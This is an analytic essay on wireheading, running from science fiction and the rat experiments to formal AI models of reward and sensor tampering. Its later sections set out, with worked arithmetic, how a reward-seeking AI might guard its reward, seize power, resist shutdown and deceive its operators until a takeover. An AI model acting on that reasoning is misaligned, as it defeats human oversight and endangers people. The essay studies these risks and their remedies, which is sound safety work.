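The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. He used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. In the glossary, he traces "wirehead" to Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" and Robinson's *Mindkiller*, and applies it to an AI that has "substituted the indicator of success or desirability for the supergoal content itself". A supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake.

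This may not be the first use of the word for an AI. Yudkowsky drew his list of frequent questions from years of discussion on mailing lists, and a draft of the book had been circulating among transhumanists since April. He also treats the idea that an AI would pursue its own pleasure as an objection he had often met, so someone on those lists could easily have called such an AI a wirehead before he did.

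Yudkowsky used the word both for a malfunction in AIs and for a mistake people make about them. The mistake, or "wirehead fallacy", is to believe that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above everything else. A subtler version is to believe that the code that registers success must become more important to the system than succeeding.

He replies that an AI doesn't need an automatic pleasure system to learn from its successes and failures. An AI that slips on a banana peel while crossing a room could, without feeling pain, work out that something had distracted it and then lower the priority of whatever part of its thinking was to blame. He also asks why an AI that would swap its goals for a counter of the goals it has achieved wouldn't go on to swap the counter for a belief that the counter is high.

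Yudkowsky's best argument is that an AI imagining a future in which its goal system has broken down and its pleasure is enormous will judge that future by its current goals, so its reaction will be, in his words, "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!"

The argument about the counter is weak. If a program chooses its actions by comparing predictions of one number in its memory, the substitution ends at that number. The argument about choice is much better, but it only covers an AI whose goals already concern something outside itself. It uses the same reasoning as the example of the cleaning robot that leaves its camera alone, and it has the same gap.

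Yudkowsky considers the malfunction, or "wirehead problem", real and uses Eurisko as his example. He applies the term to any failure in which part of a mind "cheats" and assigns itself desirability. He thinks Lenat's protected code would probably work for a young AI, but not in the long run, when the AI will need to improve its own goal system. As a first step, he proposes that the AI avoid any change that mentions the goal system until it can predict the consequences.

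Yudkowsky expects a more capable AI to do better than Eurisko because, in his design, a subgoal cannot promote itself. Suppose the AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90 per cent chance of serving some larger goal. If the subgoal could raise the stored figure to 100 per cent, it would get more of the AI's time and resources, repeating H59's trick. But a higher-level process decides on every change, based only on how well the result will serve the supergoals, and it would treat the false figure as damage. Neither Eurisko nor any other program in 2001 had such a process, so the proposal was untested.

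The fictional image remained even though Yudkowsky's definition didn't depend on it. He describes the wirehead type of failure as a "blissed-out AI", a few pages after arguing that an AI needs no pleasure.

### From Niven to the rats

Omohundro gave a more explicit basis for comparing addicts to machines. In a passage quoted on the AI Alignment Forum, he suggests that human pleasure is "the experiential correlate of an assessment of high utility", or what a good score feels like from inside. Chemicals can produce that feeling directly, so an addict who uses them corrupts their own measure of how well things are going. A machine could also corrupt its own measure.

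Berridge's work on wanting and liking weakens Omohundro's comparison a little. If an electrode creates only an urge to press again, it doesn't give the person a false sense that life is going well. The person may know that it is going badly, like the pain patient who begged her family to take the dial away. The comparison fits the drug user who feels wonderful, and the German patient at four volts, better than it fits the rats.

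Yampolskiy applied the idea of a counterfeit score widely. He lists forged money, students who buy or steal their grades, firms that pay for good reviews, fake designer goods and sex with contraception. In each case people get the reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage. These are examples of wireheading only in the broad sense. A forger, for instance, has not directly changed his own satisfaction. He still has to spend the money on something he wants, and the measure he has corrupted belongs to everyone else.

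*The Wirehead Problem*, an online essay on the same question about machines, also treats bank robbery and drug addiction as examples of wireheading. Since most people neither rob banks nor become addicted to drugs, the essay suggests that intelligent systems vary in their resistance to wireheading. It acknowledges that there is little direct experimental evidence for this. The behaviour of honest bank customers is weak evidence, because fear of prison would explain it equally well.

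Yampolskiy was more careful about attributing feeling to machines. He warned that it is tempting to equate a machine's behaviour with human pleasure-seeking, and wrote that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. He considered examples of wireheading in real machines very rare, and both of his historical examples came from Eurisko.

By then the word was credited to a different source. Yampolskiy, in a paper submitted on 7 April 2013, traces the term to the experiments of Olds and Milner. Eleven days later, Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) called their 1954 article "the original wireheading paper". Hibbard considers the rat in their experiments precisely analogous to an agent with a delusion box, an imaginary device that lets the agent control what its own sensors report. Both increase their own reward, the rat by pushing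 a bar and the agent by using the box.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, write that the term itself appeared as a short description of the 1954 experiments. But the title of Olds and Milner's paper on those experiments uses the phrase "positive reinforcement". The image behind the term comes from the rat experiments, and the name very probably comes from Niven, so an account that credits only one of them is incomplete.

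The press has continued to credit Niven with the term. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020), which introduces Stuart Armstrong's definition to general readers, says that the term comes from Niven's novels. The Next Web gives the best short version, attributing the word to Niven and tracing the phenomenon to the rat experiments. It also reports a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), that a machine addicted to reward would stay alert and work hard to protect its supply of reward.

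| Source | What it mainly calls wireheading | Origin it gives | What becomes of the rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce's essay (1999, later revised) | Electrical bliss in rats and people | Olds's rats | Death from self-neglect |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | An AI that values its indicator of success | Niven and Robinson | Not part of the explanation |
| Hibbard (2013) | An agent's use of a delusion box | Olds and Milner | They press a bar; no deaths |
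| Yampolskiy (2014) | Any direct triggering of a reward system | Olds and Milner | "Premature death" |
| Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) | Stimulation of human pleasure centres | Olds and Milner | Death from exhaustion |
| Boing Boing (2020) | An AI's control of its measuring system | Niven | Absent; Niven's addicts starve |
| The Next Web (2021) | Reward without the task | Rats for the idea, Niven for the word | No deaths in the 1950s, starvation in a later study |
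| AISafety.info | Direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism | Rat experiments | Some die of hunger or thirst |

### Errors in the retellings, and which of them matter

The dead rat in Yampolskiy's paper probably came from Pearce. Yampolskiy cites him for the rat that presses without rest and crosses an electrified grid, in wording close to that of the wireheading.com essay. His pictures of a wired rat and a wired man also come from Pearce. Yampolskiy then writes that self-stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water". Olds's own record contradicts this, since the rat that pressed for 26 hours then slept. An AI journal had thus printed as background fact a claim from an essay about human happiness. Everitt and colleagues later wrote that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, which is milder but still too general.

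The Next Web is right that no rats died in the original experiments. It dates the evidence for self-starvation to a 1971 study, but Routtenberg and Lindy had reported it in 1965.

Turchin and Denkenberger write that the rats died of exhaustion, and cite the 1954 paper. They add that experimenters often stopped before that point to study the animals' anatomy, which rather weakens the claim. They also cite the 1954 paper for rats that press a lever for cocaine until they starve, but Olds and Milner's rats were working for electrical stimulation. Pearce distinguishes the two kinds of experiment in his essay, and writes that rats or monkeys with unlimited cocaine lose up to 40 per cent of their weight and die within a month. If he is right, the drug is much deadlier than the electrode, and it is a serious mistake to attribute the death rate of one to the other.

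The mistake affects Turchin and Denkenberger's argument most, because it is about survival. They fear that cheap brain stimulation could spread as a set of instructions, that its users would stop working, having children and looking after themselves, and that this could contribute to the collapse of a civilisation. A central premise is that wireheading "is not self-limiting". Valenstein and Beer's rat is poor support for this, since it kept pressing for 20 days and survived. Their evidence from human addiction is better, and includes some 49,000 deaths from opioid overdoses in the United States in 2017.

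The rats' deaths add little to an argument about machines, because the agents in the theoretical work have one number to maximise and no hunger to ignore. The deaths can also mislead by suggesting that a creature with many needs becomes such an agent as soon as it gets access to its reward. Half of Rossi and Stutz's 16 rats kept working for food and water while the current was available. Anyone who uses the rats to show that every intelligent system will drop everything for its reward signal is relying on the half that neglected food and water, and is repeating Yudkowsky's wirehead fallacy.

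Boing Boing makes a less harmful mistake. It describes Niven's tasp as a wire in the addict's brain that feeds him current until he starves, but the tasp works from a distance and needs no wire. This doesn't affect Armstrong's definition, but it would matter in a discussion of machines that wirehead people, because it obscures the difference between someone who seeks out the current and someone who gets it from a hidden person.

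Pearce has since changed his mind about what the rat felt. *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026), a revision of the 1999 essay, describes the rat as "urgently miserable", driven by a wanting that its liking cannot satisfy. This takes account of Berridge's work but claims too much, because a count of lever presses can't establish either misery or bliss. In the revision the rat still dies, now after pressing the lever 7,000 times an hour. Olds did record that rate, but did not report that it led to a death. Pearce also writes that the rat cannot choose to stop, although Olds's rats with septal electrodes did.

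The revision adds the AI reward hacker as a new "stereotype", which Pearce dates to after 2010. He recalls that in 1999 the idea of an artificial system doing something like wireheading seemed like speculative fiction. It no doubt seemed that way to most people, but H59 had already been in print for 16 years, and Yudkowsky soon tired of the subject.

Hibbard's comparison of the bar and the delusion box is accurate about what happens once the device is in place, but it leaves out the experimenter, which is the most important omission for AI. In both cases somebody else installed the device. Olds and Milner opened the rat's skull, chose the site and connected the lever, so their experiments cannot show that an animal, let alone a machine, would try to get at its reward if it had to find the way in by itself. Eurisko cannot show this either, because Lenat had given his rules access to the whole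 program and H59 did not have to break in.

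## Wireheading in formal models of agents

Most mathematical models of wireheading, like the rat experiments, start with a subject that already has a way to reach its own reward. Researchers can then derive the exact conditions under which the agent would use it. These depend mainly on how the designer defined the agent's utility and also on how far ahead the agent plans.

### The delusion box

The standard model comes from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control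 its reward channel. Ring and Orseau gave the agent a specific device for doing so.

The box sits between the world and the agent. At each step the world produces an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. At first d leaves every observation unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box, so the agent can choose a new d at any step.

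| In the rat experiment | In the model |
|---|---|
| The lever | The part of the action that programs the box |
| The wire | The function d |
| The current | The altered observation, such as a reward of 1 |
| The experimenter who fits the wire | Nobody; the box is there from the start |

The comparison isn't exact for every agent. Hibbard points out that an agent with no reward signal has nothing equivalent to the current, so applying the term "wireheading" to it is an extrapolation. The box is also more powerful than the rat's electrode, because it can show the agent anything.

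Ring and Orseau tried the box on four agents, which differ in what they count as utility and in how they weigh the future.

The reward-seeking agent adds up the rewards, each between 0 and 1, that it expects over a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to report 1 every time. Before doing so it has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P a step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that a world with no box would pay full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

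P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If ordinary work yields a reward of 0.6, the agent switches by the time it is 71 per cent sure of the box. If the reward is 0.9, it may not switch until it is 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, for reaching its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. Its designer has defined the goal as a pattern in the agent's observations, so the box can supply the pattern. If the goal takes ten steps to reach in the world but only three faked observations, the box has an expected utility of P × 1/8, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Reaching the goal in the world has a utility of 1/1,024. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/128, so the discount for delay can lead it to try a box that it thinks almost certainly doesn't exist.

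The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes many wrong predictions while learning a complicated world, but hardly any when a box feeds it only zeros, so it uses the box to replace its observations of the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent acts to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. If it programs the box to show a row of zeros, it learns nothing about the world from them, so it prefers to observe the world itself. Ring and Orseau claim only that the best possible version of this agent "will not consistently use" the box, so it could still use it occasionally.

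Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. Such an agent avoids this form of wireheading, but only because its designers gave it no goal except learning. An agent meant to keep a kitchen clean still needs a goal about kitchens, and the problem returns.

The argument requires that the agents have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to believe in the box, that using it carries no penalty, and that the world cannot interfere with the program inside. It also requires that the three agents that use the box calculate their utility entirely from what reaches their sensors, and this assumption matters most for design. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

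### When tampering is worth the trouble

A real machine might need time to gain access to its reward signal, and would receive no reward in the meantime. Suppose that doing the intended task yields a reward of 0.6 per step, whereas tampering yields nothing for three steps and then 1 per step.

| Steps remaining | Total from honest work | Total from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5 |
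| 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 60 | 97 |

With n steps remaining, tampering yields more reward than honest work if n − 3 > 0.6n, or n > 7.5. More generally, if the break-in takes k steps and honest work earns r per step, tampering yields more when n > k / (1 − r). If r is 0.9, the same three-step break-in yields more only when more than 30 steps remain. A designer can therefore discourage tampering by increasing the reward for honest work, making the reward signal harder to reach, or shortening the period over which the agent plans. Removing the incentive completely through reward alone would require honest work to earn 1 per step. If everything the agent did earned 1, it would have no reason to tamper, but it could no longer learn anything from the reward.

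Some agents have no fixed end date and value each reward less for every step they must wait. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, tampering yields more value in this example when γ³ exceeds 0.6, which means γ must be above about 0.84. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, tampering is worth trying only if its chance of success is at least 86 per cent with ten steps remaining, or 62 per cent with a hundred.

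Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, saw a similar effect when they ran agents on the *AIXIjs* grid, where one square lets the agent overwrite its reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used this square, while those with limited computing power sometimes did not.

Africa and Ting prove a stronger result by assuming there is no delay. In their model, the agent can always take an action that manipulates the measurement and gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions never give more than some fixed amount below 1. Tampering is then best from the first step, however little the agent cares about the future. The proof compares an agent that always tampers with one that takes a single honest action and then gets as much reward as possible. The second agent loses at least the difference between 1 and the limit on honest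 reward, so if that limit is 0.6, it loses at least 0.4. It can't make up the loss later, because the first agent gets the maximum reward at every step.

This conclusion nearly restates the assumptions, which already give the agent a wireheading action that is always available and always works. Some training arrangements do provide such an action, however. In Africa and Ting's example, a language model writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. Because the grade is part of the model's output, the model can write nonsense and give itself a grade of 1 without first having to gain access to the reward mechanism.

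### Utility defined on a model of the world

In 2012 Hibbard proposed calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent builds the model from its observations, and the designer defines utility in terms of things the model represents, such as packets on a kitchen floor. Like the cleaning robot with a utility function about floors, this agent leaves its camera uncovered, because covering it would not remove the packets.

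*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* contains a short formal version of this argument. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state, which includes the floor, and a delusion, which is whatever has happened to the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

the sum, over all inner states, of (probability of that inner state, given the action) × (its utility)

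The delusion does not appear in this sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. If a designer gets the utility function slightly wrong, so that a delusion can change the utility of a state by a small amount ε, the agent's estimate of any action's value will be off by at most ε.

All this depends on the utility function ignoring the sensors, and defining utility on the state of the world does not guarantee that, because a sensor's reading is part of that state. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that ranks states by this reading, and an agent with that function has as much incentive to tamper with the sensor as any reward-seeker. The designer therefore has to define utility on the state of the world and also specify which part of that state matters.

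Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model, but thinks this is a minor objection because an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. He says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it helps less when the model is accurate and unreadable. In a neural network, the packets may correspond to a pattern of numbers that nobody has labelled, and the designer has to find that pattern before attaching utility to it.

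The way a model encodes its beliefs can also change during training. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) but, after further training, represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

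Majha and colleagues raise a different worry, that a robot rewarded for believing the floor is clean might find where its memory stores that belief and edit it. Whether this defeats Hibbard's proposal depends on when the agent consults its beliefs. If it chooses actions to maximise later rewards, and each of those rewards depends on what its memory contains at the time, then editing the memory increases its reward. But if it uses its present model to predict the state of the floor and scores that prediction, it gains nothing from an edit, because the edit would not clean the floor.

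Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent of the second kind, which plans as if it will keep using its current model. They find that it has no incentive to change the model, as long as its reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They add that the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which raises the problem of the unlabelled pattern again.

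### Reward as evidence

Even with a perfectly readable model, few people could write down a utility function for a task like making humans happy. Reward is much easier to supply, because a person can give more of it when things go well. Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning to keep that convenience. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function rather than the reward.

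On its own, this change achieves nothing. In their example a chess-playing agent isn't sure what its makers want, and considers two possibilities.

| Possible utility function | Agent's initial confidence | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. A reward of 1 after a defeat is impossible if losing is bad, so the agent will take the rigged reading as proof that losing is good and will value the defeat at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 whatever happens, so the agent chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without some further restriction, any value-learning agent of this type values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

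The restriction they add compares two predictions before the agent acts. The first is the reward the agent will actually read, including any effect of tampering. The second is the reward the resulting state would deserve, given the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take only those actions for which the two predictions agree. If the sensor is rigged, the agent is certain it will read 1 but sees only a one-in-three chance that a defeat deserves 1, so the predictions differ and the action is forbidden. Without tampering, the predictions agree and the expected value of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent avoids losing.

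Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk there tells you that you have milk, but deciding to look should not. If you decide to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you know in advance what you will see, and seeing it tells you nothing about the fridge.

Under the restriction, the formula for an action's value no longer includes the reward. The value depends only on the states the action may lead to and the agent's present beliefs about their utility. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets, but it gains nothing by manipulating them. The result is elegant because the designer needs only two sets of predictions to compare, rather than a list of forbidden kinds of tampering.

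The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one action passes the test and that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are accurate. To apply it, Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. Getting the predictions to agree is the difficult part in practice. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the predictions in situations where the designer knows the sensors are accurate. Two were enough in a toy program with ten possible utility functions, but nobody knows how many a real machine would need.

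The test does not detect every kind of tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 passes it in the neutral chess position, because the agent expects 0 there under both utility functions. Everitt and Hutter accept that the agent might tamper by accident and claim only to have removed the incentive to tamper.

A harder problem is that the agent may consider a utility function that values high sensor readings for their own sake. Everitt and Hutter concede that every reward the agent could receive is consistent with this function, and they hope the agent will initially give it too little weight to matter. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues more generally that if people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can prove it wrong. The designer therefore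 has to exclude that hypothesis, or make it very unlikely, before the agent starts learning.

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

By 2019 researchers had proposed several remedies for wireheading, but it was often unclear which problem each one addressed. Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to classify them. Each diagram has a node for each action, state, reward and reward function, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent has an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain does not guarantee an incentive, because the influence could be too weak or of the wrong kind to help.

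In the running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent itself change the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates its plans.

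| How the agent judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive, under whatever function is then in force | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, allowing for the fact that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the payment squares, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as if that function would always govern its actions | Neither avoids the user nor alters the payments, and collects diamonds |
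| By what the user really wants, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The idea of judging plans by the present function comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. An agent that judges plans this way isn't drawn to a function that rewards every outcome, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI says "Uh oh". But the agent that avoids the user also protects a mistake, because it refuses the user's correction for the same reason that it refuses to tamper. Either would lead it to stop collecting rocks.

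These results hold only if the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If people or other machines could inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the later contents of the reward function. For the agent that allows for later changes, the results also require that the reward function carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise that agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

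In a second version of the grid, the reward function is correct, but its input covers only the four squares to the upper right of the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by stepping on a certain tile, which is like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This obstructs the agent's own view if it uses the same camera to find its way, but not if the reward function has a separate camera.

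One way to prevent input tampering is to have the reward function record everything the agent has done and give a reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and stopped. This is certain to work but almost useless, because a designer who knows the correct steps could simply program them. The other way, Hibbard's, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the diamonds rather than on the latest picture.

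Everitt and colleagues' distinction shows why one remedy is seldom enough. Judging plans by the present reward function doesn't stop an agent from covering the camera, because that function also gives reward when the camera is covered. Basing reward on the agent's beliefs doesn't stop it from rewriting the function. Combining the two remedies addresses both problems under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, but the agent can still faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

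### Competing definitions

Each of these models defines tampering within a particular diagram. Other authors have tried to define wireheading in general, and their definitions classify some cases differently.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* links its four types to features of the model. An agent can game its task even if it stands outside its world, as AIXI does. It can tamper with inputs only if the reward function has an incomplete view of the world. It can tamper with the reward function or the reward signal only if its own machinery is part of the world it acts on. Gao's human example of wireheading in his strict sense is a drug that imitates dopamine, and he suggests meditation as an example of changing the reward function.

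Majha and colleagues turn the same idea into a definition. They identify six things that an agent might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, an observation, the process that produces observations, a belief, and the rule for updating beliefs. They call an agent "dualistic" if its actions can affect none of these, and "wirehead-vulnerable" if its ability to affect them makes it behave differently from a dualistic agent. They conjecture that every other conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's is specification gaming.

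Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* criticises definitions that depend on a particular causal diagram, including some of his own. He thinks they are correct but cover too few of the cases that people would call wireheading. He instead defines wireheading as the manipulation of a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, but does not specify what the channel is.

| Case | Armstrong | Majha and colleagues |
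|---|---|---|
| Overwrites its reward signal | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Threatens the person who enters the score | Wireheading | No place in their diagrams, where the human acts only before the start |
| Repairs a faulty sensor | Not wireheading, since the sensor still measures the goal | Wireheading by the letter of the definition |
| Sails in circles to score points in a boat race | Probably not wireheading | Specification gaming |

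Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may wrongly include useful repairs. Armstrong's definition handles repairs and threats better, but it relies on judgements about what counts as narrow. He doubts that the boat is wireheading, since hitting targets is a large part of that game. He would be more willing to use the term if a player ran up the score by going in circles in a richer game such as SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect a whole city.

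A diagram still requires such judgements, since somebody has to draw it. If an AI builds a dome round a barometer, for example, that person must decide whether the air inside is part of the world or part of the observation. Majha and colleagues call placing this boundary a difficult modelling choice. One commenter doubts that Armstrong's small domes would ever grow and merge, because a slight change in an agent's goal can change its best plan abruptly. In this view, an AI that cares about barometers would build small domes and one that cares about the atmosphere would build a single huge dome, but no reasonably simple goal would lead to medium-sized domes. If the commenter is right, it might be clear whether an actual agent is wireheading, even though the word's meaning is vague.

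### What has no symbol

None of these formulas contains a term for pleasure. Utility in Ring and Orseau's model is a number assigned to a history of actions and observations, and it is used only to choose the agent's next action. It is closer to wanting than to liking, though even "wanting" suggests an urge that isn't part of the model.

These models have no term for addiction either. A person who uses a drug repeatedly may come to want it more and may suffer without it, but the agent's thousandth use of the delusion box rests on the same calculation as its first. If the box stopped providing utility, the agent would go back to work as soon as it realised this, with no withdrawal. It also can't be like the pain patient who begged her family to limit her access to the dial, because it has only one utility function and so no other standard by which to disapprove of its choice. *Emergence of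 Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2019) is an exception. It proposes treating wireheading as a psychological disorder and looks for addictive behaviour in agents that learn to play the video game Snake.

The reward-seeking agent never satiates, but only because its objective has no term that makes each further reward worth less than the last, which a designer could add in one line. Its lack of satiation resembles that of Olds's hypothalamic rats, unlike his septal rats, which slowed down.

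Ring and Orseau compare their agents with human drug users and find the reward-seeker a poor match. It needs to replace only the reward in each observation, so it can keep reasoning and receiving accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to the stupefied addict because they have to replace what they see with what they want to see.

The model also leaves out hunger and thirst. The agent in the first delusion box scenario cannot die, so it has no needs to neglect. Later in the same paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the world, where something else could overwrite it, which gives the agent a sort of body that needs protection but not food.

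## What a machine in control of its own reward would do

Niven's addicts stop working, and Eurisko rewrote its own standards and then sat idle until morning. According to Yampolskiy, some writers expect the same of any system clever enough to understand and change itself. It would reward itself directly and have no reason to do anything else. In that case wireheading is mostly a commercial problem, since nobody would invest in machines that ignore their orders. Other writers expect such a machine to become more active and much more dangerous.

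### Idle or on guard

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), uses a satnav to distinguish the two expectations. A satnav given the wrong address guides you efficiently to the wrong place, but one with its internal wires connected wrongly probably just doesn't work.

Bostrom treats wireheading as the result of a misdirected goal, whereas people who expect the machine to fall into a stupor treat it as a malfunction. If a machine's goal is to maximise a reward signal, and it can edit the signal, then editing the signal achieves the goal and leaves the machine's other abilities undamaged. He discusses this in a chapter on "malignant" failures, meaning those that involve human extinction, as opposed to failures in which the AI does little. In a passage quoted by The Next Web, he says that once the signal was at maximum, the machine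 might devote its abilities to "reducing the risk of future disruption".

Suppose the machine has fixed its reward at 1 per step, and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that somebody cuts it off for good. It can expect about 100 steps of reward. If it reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, it can expect about 1,000. Even if it earned nothing and faced the old risk while building its defences, it would still gain as long as the work took fewer than about 229 steps. It could also gain by trying to seize control of the power supply. If success would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent, but half of such attempts fail and end the reward at once, it can expect about 500 steps of reward by trying, compared with 100 if it does nothing.

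Although a reward capped at 1 looks like a modest goal, the machine has no obvious place to stop, since cutting the risk by another factor of ten gives 10,000 steps. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there really are ten, and it values that more than stopping. If the reward has no cap, the machine can also use resources to increase it. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number.

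Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) by asking what an agent could learn about where its reward comes from. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. Real measurements would be flawed, but Cohen assumes a perfect one to rule out a bad score as the cause of anything that goes wrong. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

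The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose it assigns the camera explanation a probability of only 10 per cent. The box has been showing 0.6, there are 100 steps left, and holding up a card with "1" written on it takes one step. If the reward depends on the number in front of the camera, the card adds 0.4 a step, or 40 in all, so the expected gain is 4. If it depends on the number on the box, the agent loses one step's reward of 0.6, so the expected loss is about 0.5. The agent should therefore try the card, and when it does, it will read a reward of 1.

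An agent that has learned this much has the same reason to guard the card as Bostrom's agent. Extra guarding uses energy, which people need too. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news item about the paper, reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete us for energy and leave none for things like growing food. This conclusion depends heavily on the agent being sufficiently advanced, because an agent that would lose the competition would have to weigh its options differently.

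A weaker agent's best defence may be to seem useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compares the agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can take its trainers' fish instead of earning it. An AI's operators might notice similar behaviour, so the AI has a motive to deceive them and to prevent them from switching it off. If it expects far more reward after a takeover than before, it may pursue reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. Unlike Niven's addict or Olds's rat, a wireheaded cleaning robot might therefore keep the kitchen spotless for years.

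*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent with this incentive treats the people who set and enforce its goal as one more part of the environment to shape. The paper calls the incentive "formally derived", but that is true only for agents that meet the conditions of the proofs.

### What the argument for defence assumes

Defence is worthwhile only for an agent that adds up reward over a long future. The figures below use the same two risks and change only how far ahead the agent counts reward.

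| Steps the agent counts | Expected reward at 1% risk | Expected reward at 0.1% risk | Gain from defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 | 32 |
| No limit | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

An agent that considers its reward over only ten steps would not give up the reward from even one of them to build a defence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* justifies the long horizon by saying that training maximises the sum of rewards from now until the end of time. That is true of some theoretical agents, but not of the language model in Africa and Ting's experiment, which gives one answer and receives one reward for it.

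Designers could deliberately shorten the horizon, a remedy called myopia. Cohen and his co-authors discuss it along with several other remedies, and have concerns about all of them. In the interview Cohen says that a learner that maximizes only its next reward is close to an ordinary program for labelling pictures. Such a learner couldn't do much that requires planning, so a designer who wants a machine to run a company for a year cannot give it a horizon of one step. Cohen suggests that even a dog that performs tricks for treats probably plans a little, because it has to be in the same room as you to get one.

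In quantilization, another of the remedies, the agent ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent, instead of always choosing the best one. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it would be for the person. If a person would sabotage the off switch once in a million attempts, the agent would do so at most once in ten thousand. This protection weakens over many decisions, and it depends on starting from people who rarely do terrible things.

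The effect of risk aversion is harder to judge. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that risk-averse preferences don't lend themselves to ambitious investments, and a cautious agent would be put off by a takeover attempt with a 50 per cent chance of failure. But it might also dislike a constant 1 per cent risk of being cut off, so its choice depends on which danger it finds worse.

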